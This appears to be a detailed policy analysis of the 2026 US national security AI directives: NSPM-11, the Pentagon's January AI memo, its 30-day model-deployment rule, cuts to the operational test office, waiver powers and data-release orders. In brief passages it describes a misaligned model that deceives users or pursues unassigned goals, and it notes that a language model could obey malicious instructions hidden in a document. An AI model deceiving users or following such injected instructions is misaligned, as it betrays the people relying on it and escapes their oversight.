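On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced Biden's NSM-25 with NSPM-11, which covers the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies as well as the Pentagon. In the first section of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he blamed previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". In its fact sheet, the White House blamed NSM-25 for those dependencies. The text of NSM-25 gives this little support, since Biden had asked for procurement rules that would keep the market competitive and give the government "a wide range of AI systems". The criticism could still apply to what agencies did in practice.

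The second section sets out four pillars:

- Adoption: remove unnecessary barriers and give national security staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay".
- Adaptation: adapt commercial and open-source AI from a variety of suppliers, and customize or build AI where commercial products don't fit.
- Assurance: ensure that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", with rigorous testing and security measures.
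- Accountability: do not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and hold commanders and agency heads responsible.

Under the assurance pillar, Trump also required agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, or make material changes to it without government approval. A company that hosts a model or updates it remotely can often change how it behaves or cut off a customer. A contract can forbid a company to switch off a model, but to make that impossible, the government would need technical control, for example by running its own copy on its own computers. Trump's wording allows either approach.

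The third section requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in the second section. They can end a contract for default, when a contractor has failed to meet its obligations, or for the government's convenience, which requires no such failure. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency head may grant a waiver for up to a year, but must report it to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. Trump did not define a "pattern of conduct", so a company cannot tell from the text how many disputes would put its contracts at risk. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, both connect these terms with the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

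The third section also rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The third, fourth and fifth sections contain a series of tasks, eleven of which have deadlines counted from 5 June 2026.

| Task | Officials in charge | Due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems | Secretary of War | 90 days (3 September) |
| Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; White House budget director | 90 days (3 September) |
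| Issue a classified annex | Not specified | 90 days (3 September) |
| Draw up a roadmap for computing power, including secure facilities and an AI test range | President's science adviser; White House budget director | 90 days (3 September) |
| Update procurement so that agencies can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors | Secretary of War; intelligence chiefs | 120 days (3 October) |
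| Form partnerships with willing companies to protect their AI from theft and attack | Secretaries of War and Energy; Director of National Intelligence; head of the National Security Agency (NSA) | 120 days (3 October) |
| Begin joint exchanges of data and models | The same four officials | 120 days (3 October) |
| Begin to set up a reserve of AI experts from outside government | Federal personnel director | 120 days (3 October) |
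| Develop and introduce an AI curriculum for national security staff | Director of National Intelligence; Secretary of War | 120 days (3 October) |
| Write a joint strategy for AI risk management, with baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence; Secretary of War; head of the NSA | 120 days (3 October) |
| Submit standard methods for testing AI | Secretary of War, through the head of the NSA; Director of National Intelligence | 120 days (3 October) |

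The public may never see some of this work. The annex is secret, and two senior White House officials review the testing methods before publication, "where appropriate". Other tasks, including researching controllable AI and collecting intelligence on foreign AI, have no deadline.

The January memo seems to have influenced NSPM-11. Hegseth had ordered the use of "special hiring and pay authorities" and "novel talent programs", and Trump repeated both phrases in an almost identical sentence. Trump also wanted to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Hegseth's 30-day rule has the same purpose, but Trump didn't specify a number of days. Trump was closer to Biden on testing, because he called for rigorous tests and standard methods and treated them as part of adopting AI.

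### Whether NSPM-11 keeps the safeguards

Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, reads NSPM-11 as an attempt to combine speed with assurance. He argues that the government needs ways to trust the models it relies on, because it did not build them and cannot replicate them. In his reading, the memorandum provides two ways, which are influence over the companies through contracts and the government's own capacity to test what it buys. Under Biden, a civilian standards agency led voluntary safety tests of frontier models. Trump put more weight on testing within the national security agencies and on contract terms. Nguyen considers it a gap that NSPM-11 does not settle who decides which uses are lawful, and he wants Congress to write the main protections into law.

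The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, is much harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. It mainly objects that Trump removed Biden's framework of prohibited and high-impact uses and put nothing comparable in its place. It also objects to the references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", since noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too.

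The definitions in the two directives help explain the disagreement. Trump defined reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, which all concern whether a system works as its operators intend, while Biden defined "AI safety" as reducing harm to individuals and society. A surveillance tool could meet all four of Trump's standards and still harm the people it monitors. NSPM-11 addresses that harm in its accountability pillar, which prohibits unlawful surveillance and requires respect for civil liberties. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes those commitments as unusually clear but notes that no oversight body or reporting requirement backs them.

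EPIC is therefore right that NSPM-11 has fewer specific protections than NSM-25, but the policy is not simply deregulation. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, finds "more continuity than change" in it, particularly in its emphasis on human responsibility, but doubts that this White House will respect the limits it has written down. Giovanni Rocco of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was more favorable, welcoming the policy in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* as progress in modernizing defense and intelligence institutions.

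Trump ordered a governance policy to be written within 90 days. Biden had listed what his framework must contain, but Trump asked only for a policy that has "implementation and reporting requirements" and follows the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, so its drafters could restore many of the old checks or very few. NSPM-11 requires Hegseth to bring the Pentagon's AI policies, including the January memo, into line with the governance policy and review them every year. A strict policy could therefore force him to add conditions that he left out of the memo.

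## How does the memo weigh speed against risk?

Earlier Pentagon leaders also wanted the military to adopt AI quickly, and in their 2018, 2020 and 2023 strategies they treated testing and trust as part of how to do it. In the January 2026 memo, Hegseth instead listed testing among the obstacles and wrote that moving too slowly was the greater risk.

### Speed in the earlier strategies

In 2018 the Department of Defense promised to bring AI into its missions "rapidly, iteratively, and responsibly". It warned that delay carried risks too, since a military without AI would end up with "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people". It encouraged staff to take risks and learn by failing "quickly, early, and on a small scale". It also planned to develop new ways to test AI, and to fund research into AI that can explain its outputs, so that users would know when to trust them.

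The 2020 data strategy also combined speed with safeguards. The Department of Defense wanted to use data quickly and wanted troops to have "tested, secure, seamless access" to it. It planned to make compliance with data policy "a gate for authorizations to operate", the formal security approvals that software needs before it runs on a military network. Hegseth later listed these approvals among the "blockers" to eliminate.

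The 2023 strategy comes closest to Hegseth's. In it, the Department of Defense said it would manage risks "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment", with test experts, developers and users exchanging feedback throughout. This was supposed to make systems "more stable, secure, ethical, and trustworthy" and reduce the risk a little further with each release. The department also wanted "risk-adjusted" governance, which would let an office tool move faster than a targeting system.

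### What "imperfect alignment" means

Under the heading "Speed Wins" in the Department of War memo, Hegseth asked the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He did not define "alignment", and two common meanings could fit. In government offices it means agreement on a plan, while in AI research it means that a model behaves as its developers and users intend. A misaligned model might deceive its users or pursue a goal nobody gave it.

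The surrounding text favors reading "alignment" as agreement among offices. Just before this sentence, Hegseth wrote about a race, "learning speed", and measuring how quickly the department adopts AI. Just after it, he ordered the CDAO to create metrics for speed. None of this concerns how a model behaves. He used forms of "align" twice more in the memo, once to say that his strategy is "aligned with" the AI Action Plan and once to require that existing policy guidance "aligns with" his orders. When he discussed how models behave, he wrote instead about "objectively truthful" answers and ideological "tuning". His complaint in the Starbase speech about committees that never decided anything also supports this reading.

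The memo could still be using "alignment" in the technical sense, as the companies that supply the Pentagon's models do. Its next paragraph is about frontier models, and the word "risks" fits a misaligned model more naturally than an office's missing approval.

Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, discusses the sentence as part of the memo's effect on the department's culture, along with Hegseth's threat to review exercises that don't use AI. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* cites it as evidence that the memo frames delays, risk aversion and procedural safeguards as liabilities. Both interpretations are closer to the first meaning.

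That meaning could still cause harm. If a tester thinks a model is not ready and a program manager thinks it is, their offices are imperfectly aligned, and the manager can cite Hegseth as a reason to go ahead. The sentence could therefore lead the Pentagon to use a badly behaved model, even if Hegseth was only thinking about slow committees.

Hegseth also applied the comparison to all uses of AI, without giving evidence for it or making an exception for uses where a mistake could kill someone. The comparison is much easier to accept for a tool that summarizes travel rules, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, than for one that recommends targets.

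### The 30-day rule

Hegseth's most specific demand for speed is "AI Model Parity". He wrote that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old", and ordered the CDAO to arrange a schedule with AI companies that would enable it to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. He wanted this for both first installations and updates, at every level of the force.

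Read literally, the rule requires the CDAO to make 30-day deployment possible, not to install every new model. Kane and Chaudhry interpret it more strictly, as a requirement to adopt frontier models within 30 days. They note that Hegseth left the method to future guidance. He didn't say what should happen if a model fails its tests just before the deadline.

Hegseth also made the rule "a primary procurement criterion", so buyers must give it heavy weight when they choose a model. This gives a company that can deliver quickly to military networks an advantage over a slower company with a better model. He also made benchmarks for "model objectivity" a primary criterion, without ranking the two, but did not do the same for reliability or test results.

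If an AI company released a new model on 18 November 2026 and the Pentagon wanted to use it, the 30-day window would give the Pentagon only until 18 December.

Security approval comes first. Courtney found that it routinely takes the Army, Navy and Air Force three to six months, and sometimes longer. If the process started on the day of release, approval would come between mid-February and mid-May 2027. The Army would then need a separate assessment to use the model in the field, because approval for its office network does not apply there.

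Some testing could run at the same time. A 2024 Pentagon manual divides it into three stages: the model alone, the model connected to other systems, and the whole system in realistic operations. Government testers must use data that is independent of the developer's training data, so they cannot simply rerun the company's tests. Each service also decides how much evidence is enough. Courtney gives the example of software that the Air Force has certified to predict faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, Navy testers would not even have to look at the Air Force's results.

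The manual does not make deliberate attacks on the model a required stage, so a language model could pass all three stages, perform well for ordinary users, and still obey malicious instructions that an enemy has hidden in a document.

User training comes last, and Hegseth set no minimum for it. People who have learned where the old model makes mistakes have to learn where the new one does. Even if approval and testing took only 25 days, five of the 30 days would remain to explain the changes to as many as three million users.

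Contracting alone has also taken longer than Hegseth's 30-day window. In 2018 the Department of Defense called its Defense Innovation Unit "fast-moving" because the unit typically awarded contracts in less than 90 days.

Courtney suggests two ways to save time. One is to approve a platform such as GenAI.mil as a whole, so that each new model on it does not need its own security approval. This would remove much of the delay, but a secure platform can still host a model that gives bad answers. The other is to match the checks to the risk:

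- Low-risk office tools, such as chatbots, would go through automated checks within 72 hours.
- Tools that support missions, such as logistics software and aids for intelligence analysts, would get a 15-day review that builds on another service's approval.
- Targeting software and autonomous weapons would go through full testing, with no fixed time limit.

The first two groups would fit within Hegseth's window. But Courtney expects the services to resist giving up their certification powers, and did not estimate the cost.

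### When the windows overlap

Now suppose that the same company releases four models in seven weeks and the Pentagon wants all four. The table shows what that pace would mean for the Pentagon, assuming for simplicity that the releases are evenly spaced and that three months is 90 days.

| Model | Released | 30-day window ends | Three-month approval ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
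| Second | Day 16 | Day 46 | Day 106 |
| Third | Day 33 | Day 63 | Day 123 |
| Fourth | Day 49 | Day 79 | Day 139 |

If the department met the 30-day target, its staff would be working on two models at once for about half of the 79 days. At the faster end of the approval times Courtney found, all four of the company's models would be waiting together from day 49 until the first was approved on day 90.

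In May 2026 the Pentagon also went from one frontier AI vendor on its most highly classified networks to eight, Kane and Chaudhry report. If each vendor released just one model every two months, an average of four new models would arrive every 30 days. The word "enables" seems to allow the department to skip some of them, but somebody would still have to decide which ones were worth testing.

### Whether delay is the greater risk

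The approval times also support Hegseth's case for speed. If a new model makes fewer mistakes than the old one, a six-month review means six more months of avoidable mistakes. Hegseth wrote that the models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day".

That is true of AI in general, but a model that is better on average can be worse at the task a particular unit needs. The department can find this out only by comparing the old and new models on its own work. This comparison could be quick if testers had the questions and data ready before the release, which is a reason to invest in testing rather than skip it.

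The second argument for speed is that rivals are developing military AI too. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, note that other states' development of "intelligentized warfare", the use of AI throughout military operations, puts pressure on American forces to keep up. They also warn that this pressure can make institutions less willing to evaluate their plans in depth.

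The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate on a similar question. The team supporting the national strategy argued that falling behind in technology was the most dangerous risk, so adopting an imperfect strategy now was better than waiting for a perfect one. Both teams thought faster development was crucial but disagreed about whether rapid acceleration would make the country safer or lead to escalation.

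Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the Pentagon's internal barriers were "long overdue for removal", but they think military competition with rivals depends more on how widely a force uses a technology than on who fields the newest version first. On this view, a year-old model that the whole force knows how to use could be more useful than a month-old one used in a few offices. Hegseth wanted both the newest models and wide use, since he also ordered leading models for all personnel.

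Hegseth had already defended this kind of trade in a November 2025 speech on buying weapons. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", he said, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase goes wrong, and operational risk is the danger to troops and their missions. The trade makes sense when failed purchases only waste money, because troops get useful tools sooner and the department can write off the failures. It works less well if tools reach troops with hidden faults, because those faults can put the troops in danger.

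Hidden faults are Kane and Chaudhry's main concern. Testers could check the Pentagon's older, single-task systems once before fielding, because those systems stayed the same. Generative models change often, and their reliability varies from task to task. (The error rates that Kane and Chaudhry cite come from a 2025 benchmark and do not describe the models of late 2026, but the argument doesn't depend on them.)

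They also worry about "automation bias", people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. A language model can write a fluent recommendation with exact coordinates and a ranked list of targets, which can make the recommendation look more certain than it is. American forces have already used a language model in choosing targets in Iran.

Kane and Chaudhry also predict the opposite problem, that users will learn not to trust a model and will work around it if nobody has found out how it fails. Both predictions could be right, because people might trust a model too much until its first serious mistake and too little afterwards. In that case, rushing the evaluation would slow adoption, which Hegseth wants to speed up.

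Testing can take place throughout a project instead of causing a long delay at the end. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers from the start of weapon programs, test in short, repeated rounds, and continually ask users for feedback. The department fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had not addressed any of them, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of the two Armed Services Committees, published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

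### The cuts to the test office

Faster testing also requires testers, and Hegseth had already reduced their number. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The services run operational tests to see whether a weapon works for ordinary troops in realistic conditions, and the office gives the Secretary and Congress an independent assessment. The office also published the 2024 manual on testing AI.

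On 27 May 2025, seven months before the AI memo, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he also gave contracting officers seven days to end the office's contractor support. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

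Sources disagree about the size of the office before the cuts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 126 authorized positions, of which 106 were filled. But a defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had only 82 civilians and 12 military staff. Depending on the count, Hegseth cut the civilian side by 63% to 76%. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows a sharp fall in civilian positions, followed by a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026.

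The number of weapon programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 since 2021. The staff cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programs had finished testing, merged with others or ended, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight.

Staff told GAO that even with a shorter list, they had to take on more programs, some in areas they did not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. They feared that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls", meaning faults that nobody had recorded.

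Military Times reports that the office lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies in the reorganization, but gained a new cyber testing unit, which it rebuilt faster than most others. The staff also worried that the services could avoid full testing by using the "middle tier of acquisition", a shortcut for fielding equipment quickly. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such projects. AI-enabled weapons that take this route could reach troops without the office's oversight.

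GAO found a higher risk, but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault that testers had missed. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) said the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. The services still do their own testing. The office concentrates on weapons, so the cuts matter more for drone swarms and targeting software than for a chatbot that drafts emails.

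Kane and Chaudhry argue that when the Pentagon went from one frontier-model vendor to eight, it did not add enough evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity. NSPM-11 made assurance one of its pillars in June 2026, but they point out that Trump directed no funding to it.

Outsiders now have less information to judge the effects by. Congress asked the test office to report, within 60 days of the 2026 spending law's passage, on how the reorganization had affected its work, but the office had not delivered the report by May. By 31 July, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had removed all of the test office's unclassified annual reports from its website.

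## Which internal rules can now be waived, and who controls the data?

The January 2026 memo lets a new board waive requirements set by the Pentagon's own policies, but not those set by Congress. Hegseth made the same distinction in 2025, when he justified cuts to the Pentagon's test office partly by pointing to "non-statutory" work, meaning tasks Congress had not required. The memo also lets the CDAO order other offices to release their data.

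### The five blockers

Hegseth named five areas with "blockers" to eliminate and then added "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Suppose an Army logistics office wants an AI tool that predicts which trucks will break down. Any of the five could hold it up:

- Data sharing: The tool needs years of repair records, and the Marine Corps holds some of them. The Marines may refuse to share them or take months to agree, and their records may use different part numbers.
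- Authorizations to operate: Army security officials must approve the software before it runs on their network. They may repeat a review that the Air Force has already done.
- Testing and certification: Testers have to find out how often the tool misses a failing engine, which takes time, trucks and people who understand AI.
- Contracting: The office has to write down what it needs, invite offers, compare them, and sometimes defend its choice against a losing bidder.
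- Hiring: Engineers who could build or check the tool may take another job while they wait for a government offer and a security clearance.

The delays add up because the steps depend on each other. Testers cannot measure the tool's accuracy without the repair records, for example.

Hegseth also told officials to approach "equities" as if the country were at war. In government jargon, an office has equities in a decision that affects its work, and so has a claim to be consulted. He was asking officials to give such claims less weight.

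Hegseth's remedy for slow security approvals is "rapid ATO reciprocity", in which one office accepts another's authorization to operate (ATO) instead of starting again. The CDAO and the Chief Information Officer are to arrange this for "pace-pushing leaders", a group he did not define. In 2023 the Department of Defense put more emphasis on automating "Continuous Authorization to Operate", which uses constant monitoring so that staff do not have to repeat the whole approval after each update. The department needs both methods for language models, because many offices want the same model and its maker updates it often.

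The Pentagon already handles some approvals and contracts in parallel. In May, it approved the eight AI vendors for its classified networks while some were still finalizing their contracts, Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

### The Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth ordered Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, to establish a monthly Barrier Removal Board. The Board can waive non-statutory requirements and "escalate blockers for immediate resolution". The memo does not name a chair or members, but Michael may well run the Board himself, since he is responsible for setting it up.

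If the Army refused to accept the Air Force's approval of the truck tool, the project's leader could take the dispute to the Board. The Board would have to determine where the Army's requirement came from. It could waive a Pentagon policy immediately, but if the requirement came from a statute, it could only escalate the dispute, and the Deputy Secretary could not waive the statute either.

From 2022, when the Department of Defense opened the CDAO's office, the officer could request waivers of department regulations, directives and instructions that affected digital projects. The office responsible for the rule decided whether to grant the waiver and had to answer within a set time. Under the 2026 strategy, Hegseth's Board can decide on waivers itself. This prevents an office from keeping an outdated rule out of habit, but it also takes the final decision away from the people most likely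 to know why the rule exists.

Michael's position creates a conflict of interest. He oversees the CDAO and receives monthly reports on the Pace-Setting Projects, so he has a stake in their speed. He also sets up the body that can exempt those projects from the rules.

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the memo doesn't mention "compensating controls", or substitute safeguards, for waived requirements. If the Board waived a test of the truck tool, for instance, it could limit the tool to one base and have mechanics check every prediction until it could be tested. Hegseth neither forbade nor required such conditions. He also set no time limit on waivers and no duty to report them, whereas Trump's contract waivers in NSPM-11 have both.

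At Starbase, Hegseth announced a "barrier removal SWAT team" in Michael's office. According to Lopez, he gave this team the authority to waive non-statutory requirements and to take delays to the Deputy Secretary. The memo gives the waiver authority to the Board and does not mention a SWAT team. The team may be the Board's staff or just Hegseth's name for the Board.

It matters whether the Board or the permanent team can grant a waiver, because the team could act between the Board's monthly meetings. GAO reports that the department counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026. If each use led to one problem a year for the Board, it would face about 32 at every meeting.

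No specific waiver from the Board or the SWAT team has become public. Kane and Chaudhry credit the Board with starting the Pentagon's "acceleration effort" and write that the department cleared many non-statutory barriers over 18 months, but they name no rule that the Board waived. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Board has mostly removed duplicate paperwork or has also set aside important tests. Kane and Chaudhry expect AI to remain confined to "a handful of early-adopter offices" unless the department also builds up its policies, workforce and infrastructure. Waivers could add to that problem if each one helps a single project and leaves the rule in place for everyone else.

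In 2023 the Department of Defense also wanted to "remove policy barriers", but it planned to do so by building consensus among its offices and then revising the policies. That approach was slower, but a revised policy applies to everyone. Some of that work continues. GAO describes policy "sandboxes" in which the CDAO's staff and other agencies compare real uses of AI with existing policy to find gaps and risks.

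### What the Board cannot touch

Congress put new requirements for military AI into law shortly before Hegseth signed the memo. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defense act for fiscal year 2026. Many are meant to speed up adoption, but others require the Pentagon to write standards and frameworks. One creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials. According to Courtney, the act also requires a cybersecurity framework for AI, teams to assess AI models, and "sandbox" environments for trying out AI. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reports that another section ordered a review of how the department secures its AI, with findings due to Congress by 31 August 2026.

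The Pentagon has also continued to write its own rules, including a software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. The instruction requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical code. Teams must also test AI-written code in the same way as other code and record which models they used (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The Board could waive this instruction because the Chief Information Officer issued it.

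The table sorts some requirements by whether the memo's wording would let the Board waive them.

| Requirement | Source | Can the Board waive it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test AI systems in three stages | Pentagon manual, 2024 | Yes |
| Have a person approve AI-written changes to safety-critical code | Pentagon instruction, 2026 | Yes |
| Send transaction data from business systems to Advana every day | Pentagon financial regulation | Yes |
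| Repeat a security review that another service has done | Policies of the services | Yes |
| Protect information systems in proportion to the risk | Federal Information Security Modernization Act | No |
| Set up an AI Futures Steering Committee | Defense act for 2026 | No |
| Report to Congress on the security of military AI | Defense act for 2026 | No |
| Maintain an independent office for operational testing | Act of Congress, 1983 | No |
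| Award contracts through open competition, unless an exception applies | Competition in Contracting Act | No |
| Restrict the disclosure of personal records | Privacy Act | No |

Many procedures combine statutory requirements with internal policy. Congress requires the Pentagon to protect its computer systems, but the procedure for granting an authorization to operate comes from policy. The Board could therefore shorten the procedure or accept another office's approval, but it could not put an unprotected system on the network.

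Some rules come from neither Congress nor the Pentagon. NSPM-11 is a presidential directive, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation governs purchasing across the government and has its own process for exceptions. Both are literally "non-statutory," but a Pentagon board cannot overrule the president or rewrite a government-wide regulation. Hegseth did not address this limit on the board's power in the memo.

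Only Congress can remove the barriers it created, and it has removed some of those that affect contracting. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*, a law firm's review of the act, describes an effort to shift the whole purchasing system toward speed, value and weapons readiness. But some of the changes depend on new regulations, which can take two to four years or longer, while the Board can waive an internal Pentagon rule at its next meeting.

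### The CDAO's move under Emil Michael

The CDAO originally reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, then Kathleen Hicks, who also made the officer one of the Secretary's principal staff assistants, a group that includes the under secretaries.

Her successor, Steve Feinberg, moved the CDAO under Michael on 14 August 2025. The order gave Michael's office "authority, direction, and control" over the CDAO, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise*. Feinberg wrote that the change carried out the AI Action Plan's directive to drive AI adoption in the department (Congressional Research Service, *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, 2025). The CDAO's announcement (2025) described the move as a way to speed up the use of AI across the department.

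Feinberg also started the work that led to the January memos. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that he gave Michael 60 days to deliver "a comprehensive DoD AI strategy", three months to recommend changes to the CDAO's charter, and 120 days to propose a future for Advana and Maven Smart System. The strategy was due in mid-October 2025, so Hegseth signed it almost three months late.

The move put another official between the CDAO and the Deputy Secretary, but it also placed the CDAO closer to the Pentagon's research agencies. In the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), one of the two memos released with the AI strategy, Hegseth grouped the CDAO with DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and several other bodies. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem* describes them as "a single, cohesive innovation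 ecosystem" led by Michael. Hegseth's memo also created a "CTO Action Group" to clear "bureaucratic blockers", as Holland & Knight points out, so Michael has two groups for removing obstacles.

Hegseth's later call for a "Wartime CDAO" gave the officer no new authority over security approvals, which other officials still grant. The officer's new power is over data. The office received this larger role while short of staff to oversee Responsible AI, with only three of its ten posts for that work filled by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

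### Data policy from 2020 to 2023

The seven goals of the 2020 data strategy describe what data needs before other people can use it. A truck's repair record is visible if an authorized mechanic can learn it exists, accessible if the mechanic can retrieve it, and understandable if it comes with a description of its contents. It is linked if a common identifier connects it to other records about the same truck. It is trustworthy if its origin and quality are known, interoperable if other systems can exchange it without changing its meaning, and secure if only authorized people can see or alter it.

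In the strategy, the Department of Defense called for a shift from "the need to know" to "the responsibility to provide". Offices were to share data by default and restrict it only when law or department-wide policy required this and where security, privacy or ethics were at stake. The department wanted to settle disagreements about data at "the lowest level possible".

Hicks turned the goals into orders on 5 May 2021. The Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021), the memo that Hegseth later cited, contains five "DoD Data Decrees":

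1. Share data as widely as possible, and treat all of it as belonging to the whole department.
2. List data in a catalog that covers the department, along with instructions for connecting to it.
3. Let other software read the data automatically, through interfaces that no single company owns.
4. Store data so that it does not depend on particular hardware or software.
5. Follow the best industry practices for controlling access, encrypting data, and monitoring and protecting it.

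Hicks gave the Chief Data Officer access to all department data and told the officer to "facilitate the adjudication" of disputes over sharing. The officer could bring two offices together, but the memo did not authorize the officer to order either one to hand over its data.

The 2023 strategy built on the decrees and repeated that "all DoD data is an enterprise resource". It put more emphasis on quality, with seven tests that include accuracy, completeness and timeliness. Repair records, for example, could be easy to find but useless for predicting breakdowns if half the dates were wrong. The Department of Defense wanted the offices that produced the data to look after it as a "product" for other users, and rejected the idea of a central team to manage everyone's data.

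### The 2026 data orders

Hegseth kept the data decrees. In his January 2026 memo, he ordered the CDAO to enforce them and every component to comply. He also demanded, within 30 days, the data catalogs that Hicks had required almost five years earlier. He asked for "federated" catalogs, so the services still keep their own data.

His main addition was to authorize the CDAO "to direct release of any DoW data to cleared users with valid ...". The CDAO had been able to see all department data since 2022, under a power that Congress first gave to the Chief Data Officer. For example, it could already have examined the Marine Corps' truck records, but the new authority also lets it order the Marines to release them to the Army's developers.

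Hegseth also gave any office that denies a CDAO data request seven days to justify the denial to Michael, who must then fix the problem or take it to the Deputy Secretary, the department's second-in-command. Under the 2020 strategy, such disputes would have been settled at the lowest level.

The seven-day rule has gaps. In the memo, it covers only requests from the CDAO. Hegseth spoke more broadly of "data access requests" in his Starbase speech, quoted by GovWin IQ, and warned that offices "better have a good justification". Michael has no deadline to decide. An office could also delay without formally refusing, and the memo does not specify when a delay counts as a denial.

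Intelligence data will be harder to open up. Hegseth ordered "parallel treatment" for it, with ways to use it where it is stored due within the same 30 days. But intelligence agencies inside the Pentagon, such as the NSA, also follow rules from the Director of National Intelligence, whom Hegseth cannot overrule.

Hegseth did not mention data quality in the AI memo. Developers may therefore get the records sooner but still have to find and correct errors in them, which could take longer than resolving the dispute over access.

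### Advana and the War Data Platform

The Pentagon's data platform, Advana, began during Trump's first term. The Chief Data Officer chose it in December 2020 to provide data catalogs on the department's unclassified and secret networks, according to OToole's *Advana Enterprise Platform Capabilities*. OToole also cites the financial regulation that requires business systems to send Advana their transaction data every day. In 2021 Hicks made Advana the single authoritative data platform for the department's top leaders.

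Advana kept growing, and by January 2026 Feinberg's office considered it too complicated for what the department now wanted from AI. The Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), issued from the Deputy Secretary's office on the same day as the AI strategy, divided the program among three teams:

- The War Data Platform team expands Advana's core, which brings together data from many systems, and gives AI agents and other software a standard way to use it.
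- The Advana for Financial Management team supports the department's audits.
- The War Data Platform Application Services team reviews the remaining applications, moves the useful ones to the new platform, and helps offices connect their own.

With a shared core, a developer would not need a separate connection to every data source. An AI agent that plans deliveries could get information about fuel, spare parts and trucks through one interface. The CDAO's power to release data would also be easier to use, because an order could take effect on a platform that already holds the data.

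The department wants a clean audit of its working capital funds for fiscal year 2027 and of the whole department for 2028. The memo gave the Comptroller, who manages the department's finances, the same "independence and control" over the financial part of Advana as a military service would have. Unlike the AI strategy, it also called for quality checks on financial, purchasing, logistics and readiness data.

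The CDAO had 60 days, until 10 March, to submit a plan for the new platform and to review all of Advana's applications with the Comptroller. Formal requirements were due after 120 days, on 9 May. The CDAO must also update the Deputy Secretary every 45 days until the platform and the financial program are fully working.

The January 2026 memo put off a decision on Advana's long-term status. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon memo lays out push for Advana to become formal program* reported that in March 2025 an acquisition official asked for the documents needed to make Advana a program of record, with drafts due within 30 days. Under the new memo, the CDAO does not have to make a recommendation until 270 days after the two programs are fully working, and the memo sets no date for when they must be fully working.

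### Faster access, security and privacy

The best argument for Hegseth's approach is the record of the earlier policies. The Department of Defense warned in 2020 that commanders could not get reliable data in time to act on it. It adopted goals that year, issued decrees in 2021 and published another strategy in 2023, but in 2026 Hegseth still complained that too much data was "stranded". An office that keeps its data to itself avoids work and the risk of a leak, while most of the harm falls on other offices. It has less to gain from withholding data when a central official can order its release.

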